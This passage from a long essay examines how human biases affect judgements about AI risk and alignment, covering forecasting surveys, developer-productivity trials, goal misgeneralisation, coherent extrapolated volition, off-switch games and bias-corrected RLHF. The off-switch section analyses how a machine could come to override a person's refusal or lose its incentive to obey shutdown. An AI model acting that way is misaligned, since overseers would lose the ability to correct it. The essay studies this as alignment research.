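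AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When others answered the same question about every occupation, their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. At least one of the forecasts must be far off, though the survey does not show which.

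Estimates of the danger also depend on how the question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was a few per cent when people gave a percentage, but below one in a million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events. The percentage format may push answers up, because few people think of writing 0.0001%, and the rare events may act as low anchors. A poll that used only one format would misrepresent how worried the public is.

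*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of a shared error about how useful AI is. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

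Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%, although Becker and colleagues offered to pay them for accuracy. The programmers' error after the fact is more surprising, since they had just done the work. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Kahneman and Klein thought intuition was unreliable without this kind of feedback.

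The trial was small, and the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown contradicts the programmers' estimate. Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may be specific to large, mature projects with high standards and to the AI tools of early 2025.

Such a result can quickly become outdated. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the test with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the original trial, AI now appeared to cut the time by 18%, close to the saving the original group had wrongly believed it achieved. For the new recruits, the apparent saving was 4%. Both results are also compatible with no saving.

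METR does not trust these figures. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most. METR thinks that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

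Programmers may be able to tell which tasks AI will help with, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the same data to estimate that AI saved 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a large saving, compared with 6% overall.

The question may also have caused part of the original error. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, which it distinguished from how much faster they worked. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive chart she would otherwise have skipped gains something useful but doesn't finish any earlier. If the programmers in the trial were reporting how helpful AI felt, they misjudged their speed but weren't wrong about everything they valued.

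Forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert it surveyed was still substantially underestimating progress.

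The experts in METR's trial expected too much of AI, while those in the institute's surveys expected too little. These results are compatible because the trial measured how AI affected skilled workers on familiar projects, whereas the forecasts concerned scores on difficult tests. Together they are evidence against a general bias that makes people underrate AI, but neither measures anyone's judgement of danger. In the 2022 tournament, how accurately people forecast near-term events was not clearly related to how much risk they saw in AI, so even a good forecasting record did not show whose view of the danger to trust.

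### Biases that exaggerate the danger

All of these biases could also make people too worried. In Davies and Roy-Stang's examples, someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger of AI, and someone who has just watched a cheerful film may underestimate it. People might also treat a few failures as proof that AI is uncontrollable and impose precautions that hold back useful systems.

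Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. But writers who warn about AI also use memorable stories, such as those of the Golem Genie and the galaxy of smiling faces. Added detail can make a story more convincing but less probable, as in the Linda problem.

Real disasters can mislead in a similar way. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the *Titanic* and Chernobyl to argue that people have trouble believing in a disaster that authorities have declared impossible, even after it has begun. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, says these are the only claims in the book it is qualified to assess. The examples show that people sometimes ignore serious warnings, but they include only disasters that happened. Finding out how often ignored warnings prove right would also require counting the ones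 that came to nothing. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The warning about its seals stands out in hindsight, but preventing the accident would have required acting on every warning that looked equally serious at the time.

People who worry about AI also make overconfident forecasts. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance of someone developing AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and later thought this "complete gibberish". In his other chapter, he says early researchers who expected layered neural networks to produce intelligence were like alchemists. Today's language models are such networks, trained with the method he mentions. He may still be right that those researchers had no good reason for their belief, but a reader in 2008 would not have guessed that the approach was about to succeed.

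Both sides can appeal to the same bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely several things are to all happen. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith divided the danger from power-seeking AI into six claims that must all be true and multiplied their probabilities to get a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Listing the steps guards against being carried away by a good story. Soares has argued instead that there are many routes to disaster and that survival requires many things to go right. Both arguments are consistent with probability theory. Which one fits depends on how AI systems work and how easily people could correct them, not on psychology.

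Group loyalty also affects both sides of the debate about AI risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classifies doubts about AI risk, compares them with other scientific scepticism, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to reduce them. In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski similarly tried to explain why people believe in the risk, arguing that the idea of superintelligence appeals to clever people partly because it flatters them. Either explanation could be true of some people, but neither shows whether AI is dangerous.

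Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can do harm, because someone who looks for them only in opponents becomes better at dismissing unwelcome evidence. He advises readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before mentioning psychology, and asks why the psychology would matter if there are no such errors. By this standard, his list of biases can help explain why few people worked on AI safety, but it can't show that everyone else was wrong to neglect it, and most neglected dangers are neglected for good reason.

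Defenders of the argument can reply that the pressures are unequal, since companies earn money by releasing AI systems and lose it by delaying them. This is reasonable, but safety organisations also depend on people taking the danger seriously, and the amount of money at stake on each side does not show whose estimate is more accurate.

A better reply is that doubts about everyone's judgement can justify some research without proof that the danger is large, provided that the research is likely to work. In a 2023 project at the Forecasting Research Institute, people who were worried about AI and people who were not spent eight weeks discussing their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Suppose a research programme costs 1 unit of money and would remove a tenth of the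 risk of a disaster that would cost 10,000 units. The programme is worth funding if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. The sceptics' estimate is just above that, so even they should agree to fund it. If the research removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 1% and the sceptics should refuse.

### What an unbiased designer would still face

A designer with no biases would still not know everything, and a system she trained could learn a goal she did not intend.

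Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a simple video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct and the researchers knew exactly what they wanted, but the program had learned to go right, because during training this worked as well as going for the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

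Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but someone first has to think of varying the coin's position. A language model is used in an enormous variety of situations after its release, and even a perfectly rational designer could not test them all beforehand or know which differences from training would matter.

Bias can add to this problem at two points. If *w* is the chance that a system learns a wrong goal and *c* is the chance that reviewers catch it, the chance of releasing a system with an undetected wrong goal is

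w(1 − c)

If *w* is 20% and *c* is 90% for unbiased people, they would release such a system 2% of the time. If bias makes the designers' instructions worse and the reviewers more trusting, raising *w* to 30% and lowering *c* to 60%, the figure rises to 12%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how bias could cause most of the failures even though removing it would not prevent them all.

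The case for alignment research therefore does not depend on people being biased. Someone who rejected every experiment in the psychology of judgement could still accept it because of the coin example. Bias matters more to what the research should cover. If wrong goals came only from gaps in training, developers could concentrate on more varied training and better tests. But extra tests are less useful if reviewers accept wrong answers that look right, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did, so alignment research should also include research on human judgement.

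Bias also weakens a common argument for waiting, that developers will notice a problem in time and fix it. The programmers in METR's first trial used AI for weeks without noticing that it slowed them down. A system's wrong goal could be easier or harder to notice than a slowdown, but people can't assume that experience will reveal it.

### Research, delay, audits or narrower systems

Someone who accepts that people judge AI badly might conclude that people should build it more slowly, or not at all. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the biases to argue for work on friendly AI, but in 2025 he and Soares called for an international halt to developing superintelligence because they did not expect researchers to solve the alignment problem in time.

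Research on human error gives some support to this change. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. Yudkowsky cites psychology students whose theses took 55 days on average, a week longer than their worst-case predictions. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that safety researchers are likely to make the same mistake. If alignment research takes longer than its planners expect while other companies keep building more capable systems, funding it is not enough. Confidence that research will make a superintelligence controllable might itself be an illusion of control.

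Delay also has drawbacks, including the loss of whatever good the systems would do, and it reduces error only if people use the time to prepare. A ten-year pause during which nobody studied how to set or check an AI system's goals would leave the designers as unprepared as before. Most supporters of a pause therefore also support research.

Outside auditors are a better remedy for some of the biases than research is. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend that people outside a project evaluate it before launch, and that organisations exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from the decision. Auditors who haven't spent years on a system have less reason to defend it, so outside evaluation could reduce escalation of commitment and the effects of familiarity. They also suggest that developers write down their forecasts, so that they can't misremember them in hindsight, and commit in advance to what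 they will do if a system shows a dangerous ability, so that they think about the danger before a launch date is close.

Auditors may be as prone as developers to overlook the scale of a harm or trust a confident answer. They also need reliable evidence. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank statements, but nobody has an equivalent record of what an AI system is really pursuing. Audits therefore require some alignment research, especially on how to check a system's goals.

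Narrower systems would reduce that need. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from many services with limited tasks, without building a single agent with broad goals. A program that only predicts protein shapes gives answers that a laboratory can test, so its users get the feedback that makes judgement reliable. This works less well for tasks such as running a company or advising a government, where results arrive late and people disagree about what counts as success. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build general systems.

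Alignment research can add to the danger it is meant to reduce. Researchers developed RLHF partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which drew more money into building stronger ones. Whether RLHF did more good than harm depends on how much safer the resulting models are than the ones companies would have built otherwise, and nobody has measured that.

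The evidence of bias supports a general precaution against relying on unaided judgement where mistakes are serious and slow to appear. It supports research on friendly AI in particular only if companies are likely to build very capable general systems anyway, and if researchers can first find better ways to set and check those systems' goals. These researchers have biases too, so the value of their work also depends on whether their methods can correct errors that the designers share.

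## Designs that try to correct for human error

Researchers have proposed several ways to build AI that benefits people even though those who set and check its goals make systematic mistakes. One is to have the system act on what people would want after reflection instead of what they say they want. Another is to leave the system uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to ask people what they want. Developers can also correct the human ratings they train on, or have AI models do the rating.

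### Idealised preferences

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should start from the volition of humanity as a whole, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). He explains volition with an example in which Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, while his *volition* is to have the diamond, so someone who hands him box A does what he asked without helping him.

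The AI would start with a detailed model of each person's mind and everything else it knows. It would then predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these predicted wishes agree. For example, suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. It leaves the murder out of Fred's predicted wishes because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

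Yudkowsky describes three difficulties in predicting a person's future wishes. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wishes are. *Muddle* is how much they contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. He says that when spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

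Philosophers had already developed similar ideas, known as *full-information theories* of value. Richard Brandt (1979) held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) argued that a person's good is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend these theories because reflection might remove contradictions from people's values, make them simpler and allow for moral progress. Reflection might also make different people's values converge. For example, two people who want to worship different gods may come to want more similar things if both learn that neither god exists.

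Muehlhauser and Helm suggest reading people's values from the brain's goal-directed system, which would give this process a starting point. This method could correct for the influence of habit, such as when someone keeps buying a brand she no longer likes. It would not correct a false belief or a framing effect that persists when people think carefully.

CEV deals most convincingly with errors like Fred's, where one missing fact separates what he asks for from what he wants. What he would want after years of education is less clear, because it depends on the education. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures would produce different Freds, who would write different AIs. An idealising procedure also has to present facts and arguments in some order. Its designer could therefore unintentionally affect what people end up valuing, much as the order of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers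 in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

David Sobel (1994) raised a further problem for full-information theories. To compare all the lives she could lead, a person would need to know what each is like to live. But some lives, such as a sheltered life in a small religious community, depend on not knowing the alternatives. Nobody can experience that ignorance and remember every other life at the same time.

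Different people's idealised wishes may not converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the CEV proposal, suggests that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about other things. An AI that acts only where people agree would then prevent some disasters and leave many disputes alone. The same account recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an advanced AI a complicated goal. Nobody has that confidence now, so CEV is a proposed goal rather than a method that engineers can test.

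In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider a kind of error that more information might reveal but not repair. Suppose someone learns that a pill made her believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, people's moral values have a similar problem, because natural selection favored values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

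Such arguments could affect idealised preferences in several ways. People who knew the origins of their loyalty to their own group might give some of it up. They might also change their minds about whether the preferences of animals or digital minds should count. Even their idea of a fair way to combine preferences might have evolved because it helped groups cooperate. Dale and Saad note that these arguments are extremely controversial. But an idealised person would still have to decide how far to accept them, and philosophers with the same evidence disagree about that.

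### Machines that are unsure of the goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes keeping the machine uncertain about what humans want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

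An *assistance game* is a mathematical version of these principles. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment to achieve the person's objective, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates these probabilities after every human action. The person can choose actions that help the robot learn her objective, unlike someone whom a machine only observes.

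In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of a program that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The program thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the program asks first and Alice judges correctly, she accepts whenever the value is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and the average value in those cases is 30, so asking is worth

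0.6 × 30 = 18

The program does better by asking because Alice prevents the bad bookings. A more capable machine has the same reason to let her switch it off, since she would do so only when its plan was bad for her.

This changes if Alice makes mistakes. The program gains by asking only if the hotels she refuses would, on average, have been bad for her:

value of booking − value of asking = P(she refuses) × average value of the hotels she refuses

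| Alice's judgement | Value of asking | Average value of hotels she refuses | Better for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 18 | −20 | Ask |
| Wrong 10% of the time, at random | 15.4 | −13 | Ask |
| Wrong 40% of the time, at random | 7.6 | 5 | Book without asking |
| Overrates every hotel by 20 | 16 | −30 | Ask |
| Underrates every hotel by 50 | 5.5 | 5 | Book without asking |

Asking can therefore be worthwhile even when a person is biased. But if the program estimates that her refusals are usually mistakes, it has a reason to ignore them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues more generally that a machine's decision to defer depends on its confidence in its own judgement and in the human's. The human may have inconsistent preferences or respond too slowly, for example when stock trades take milliseconds.

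The program could also be wrong about how Alice errs. If its designers assume that she underrates hotels by 50 when she actually judges them correctly, it books without asking, and she gets 10 on average instead of 18. If she then refused a hotel, the program would estimate its value to her at 5 and would have reason to override her, though the hotels she refuses are worth −20 to her on average. An unfounded belief about human bias can remove a machine's reason to accept correction. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed similar cases, in which errors in a machine's model of what people value remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

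The opposite mistake is to treat Alice as accurate, which leaves her in control but does not correct her bias. If she overrates every hotel by 20, a quarter of the hotels she accepts are bad for her. The program also overestimates the average value of those hotels, at 30 instead of 20.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) represents human error in the off-switch problem with a smooth curve, much like the noisy-choice model. If the curve is centred on zero, it allows only for random slips. To represent Alice's enthusiasm for hotels, someone would have to know how far to shift the curve sideways. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this distance cannot be worked out from her choices alone.

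*The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges the assumption that people have a single utility function to discover. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, can conflict and have no common scale for comparison. If he was right, a machine that assigns probabilities to different utility functions may be considering only wrong ones. This matters less for hotels than for political questions. A designer could add the possibility that no single ranking exists, but the machine would then need a different rule for deciding what to do.

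Until recently, computers could solve only very small assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program from the same year, as the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. This is evidence that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about a complicated goal. But a person who knows which house she wants to build has a much clearer goal than one who is deciding what she values.

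### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

Developers can also keep RLHF and try to correct the human ratings. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust how much a reward model learns from each one. They start from the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(1 over 2) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

As before, *r* is an answer's reward and σ turns a number into a probability. Here β measures how closely a rater's choices follow the rewards, as in the noisy-choice model. Developers normally use the same β for every rating. Horter and colleagues have an AI model estimate the probability *D* that a bias influenced a particular choice, then set

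β = σ(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply β falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. If a rater avoids the usual mistake in the Linda problem, the rating keeps its full weight. A method that discounted every rating of a difficult question would lose the most useful ones.

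Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions that psychologists or AI researchers had designed to reveal biases. The smaller set, BRU, has 205 questions about eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 30,000 questions about 30 biases. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer. They trained language models on these ratings and measured how often the models gave the correct answer to new questions. The results for CogBias were:

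| Biased ratings for each correct one | Same β for every rating | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on three biased ratings for each correct one reduced this to 1.8%. The training amplified the shared bias, since a quarter of the ratings favoured the correct answer.

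A simple calculation explains why changing β for every rating at once does not help. If a question has three biased ratings and one correct rating, the reward model scores the correct answer higher only if

β for the correct rating > 3 × β for each biased rating

No single value of β can satisfy this, but a method can if it can tell the ratings apart and give them different values. The method still needs some correct ratings, because if every rater makes the same mistake, giving their ratings less weight weakens the evidence for the wrong answer without adding any for the right one.

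The method depends heavily on how well an AI model detects bias. For 21 kinds of bias in CogBias, this detector identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and accuracy after training was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds where the detector was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. When Horter and colleagues added random errors to the bias estimates, the adjusted weights still did more good than harm. But they recalculated the weights without retraining the models, so this test does not show how much of the improvement in accuracy would remain.

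The results on BRU were weaker. The corrected model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 9 to 10% for the models trained with a fixed β. Its gain of 8.3 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant, because only 21 questions were left for testing. Training on CogBias did not noticeably lower the model's score on a general test of truthfulness.

The main limitation is that the biased ratings were simulated. Real raters make several kinds of mistake at once, and their chosen answers may differ in quality as well as bias. For each kind of bias in CogBias, the researchers also used about twenty questions with known answers to find cases where the AI model's verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed them. A developer could do this for the Linda problem, but not as easily for a question about how tactful a doctor should be. The tests compared the method only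 with fixed or random values of β, so they don't show how much better it is than ignoring the raters and training on the AI model's own verdicts.

A developer could check for consistency without such a model by asking each rater the same question in two forms and keeping only the answers that agree. This would catch people whose choice depends on the wording, but it could discard many answers. If the same people had answered both versions of the disease problem and split as the two groups did, at least half would have contradicted themselves. The check also misses errors that a rater makes consistently, such as favoring flattery.

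Better questions can prevent some errors. A developer can randomise the order of the answers, state risks as counts, and let raters say that both answers are bad. When a question has a factual part, the developer can have a program check that part or show raters the evidence, so they don't have to guess.

### Models that apply written principles

AI models can replace many human raters. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the developers train it on the improved versions. The model then uses the same principles to compare pairs of new answers. A reward model learns from these comparisons, as it would from human ones. In the original experiment, people still rated how helpful answers were, while the model rated how harmful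 they were.

Having a model rate answers against written principles, instead of using human raters, removes errors caused by tiredness, boredom or distress, and lets a developer rate far more answers. People can also read the principles and argue about them, which is harder to do with the habits of a large group of raters. If raters are known to prefer flattery, developers can write a principle that lowers the rating of flattering answers. The method does not correct a bias that nobody has noticed, because nobody will write a principle against it.

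Harrison Lee and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human ratings as feedback for training models to summarize online posts. Human judges preferred the model trained on AI ratings to one trained only on worked examples 71% of the time. They preferred the model trained on human ratings to the examples-only model 73% of the time, and the difference between 71% and 73% was not significant. AI ratings can therefore match human ones on an ordinary task. But because people judged the results, the experiment could not detect errors that the AI raters and the human judges shared.

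AI raters have biases too. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked models to compare two answers, then asked again with the order reversed. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the other models did worse. Newer models may be more consistent, and a developer can discard verdicts that change with the order. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models also tended to rate their own writing above writing by people and other models, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. Discarding inconsistent verdicts does not solve this problem.

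Horter and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire human-like biases from both the text they learn from and later training. Cheung and colleagues found an exaggerated preference for doing nothing in models. If a model with this preference rated advice to train other models, those models might learn it too. Asking a thousand copies of the rating model would be no better than asking one, because the copies would have almost exactly the same bias. Wu's tests suggest another weakness, since many model judges changed their verdicts when someone simply disagreed.

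A model may be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it. In Horter and colleagues' CogBias test, a small model that had not been trained on the questions answered 42.4% of them correctly. A version of the same model picked out the biased answer in a pair 82.2% of the time, after the researchers corrected the direction of some verdicts. The figures are not directly comparable, because guessing between two answers would give 50%, but they offer some support for using a model as a critic even when its own answers are unreliable.

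Dale and Saad see more promise in AI feedback for tasks that divide into parts. Models could check a 10,000-line mathematical proof step by step, which would take people too long. A moral argument is harder to divide, because whether one step is sound may depend on views about several others. Models that each check one part could approve every part of an argument that is flawed as a whole.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

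All of these designs need someone to decide what counts as an error. Programmers choose how to idealise people's wishes in CEV and how to model human mistakes in an assistance game. Someone also has to decide which ratings are biased and which principles an AI rater should follow. These people have biases too, and so would anyone who corrected them. This creates a *regress*, in which each correction would need checking too.

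Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", because asking what humanity wants requires a procedure that already works fairly well. He hoped that people's extrapolated wishes could then be used to choose a better replacement, so that the programmers would not have to get everything right. But he accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard.

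Dale and Saad describe a more severe case, in which evolution has made all human values deeply mistaken. A designer might then tell an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. But her belief that this is the right instruction is also a value judgement, so the same argument undermines it. No correction could answer a doubt this general, because every reason for making it would be equally doubtful. The psychological evidence shows particular errors under particular conditions, which does not support such a general doubt. Researchers could identify those errors only because they trusted other judgements, such as a measurement of Mount Everest or a proof in probability theory.

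One way to stop the regress is to have people check each other. This works when their errors differ, or when one of them can show the others where they went wrong, as in the Linda problem. Suppose three reviewers each approve a bad plan 10% of the time. All three will approve it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they make the same errors.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They suggest testing it by giving the members invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then asking them to vote on killing someone for a small increase in the parliament's budget. If the rules required unanimity, one vote against would prevent the killing. But members built from the same language model, as in their example, might share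 errors despite their different instructions. The design also assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, which Dale and Saad admit is untrue in combat or on a motorway.

Tests with known answers provide an independent check on whether a correction works. They also show that the corrector need not be free of bias. Suppose a share *q* of ratings are wrong, and a correction fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones but spoils a share *s* of the right ones. It reduces the number of errors if

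cq > s(1 − q)

Suppose 20% of ratings are wrong, and a correction fixes half of those but makes 5% of the correct ratings wrong. Errors then fall from 20% to 14%. If only 5% of ratings were wrong initially, the same correction would increase errors to about 7%. Even a modest improvement can be valuable, because training amplifies whatever bias remains.

A developer can measure *c* and *s* only where the answers are known, so this reply works well for arithmetic, medicine and much of computer programming. For questions of value, the developer has to assume that a method for correcting factual errors will also work. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI model reinterprets people's choices, but reply that they do this only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is good for the Linda problem, where the correct answer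 can be proved, but weaker for loss aversion or impatience, which may be part of what someone values.

Later reflection can help people correct mistakes about what they value. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and a person who regrets a purchase can make a different one next time. For this to work, people must be able to notice the result and reverse it, and their judgement must be independent of the choice they are judging. The participants in Johansson's experiments came to prefer faces that they wrongly believed they had chosen, so satisfaction afterwards does not prove that a choice was right. A machine that changed people's values could make them approve of almost anything.

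Yudkowsky considered asking a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted result of an irreversible decision beforehand and answer yes or no. The judge would have to be tolerant, because even a good future might contain something shocking. He points out that many Americans of 1800, including most opponents of slavery, would have been horrified by interracial marriage in 2000. A judge with the prejudices of 1800 might have rejected a better future, but one who approved whatever people later came to accept would not protect against a bad one.
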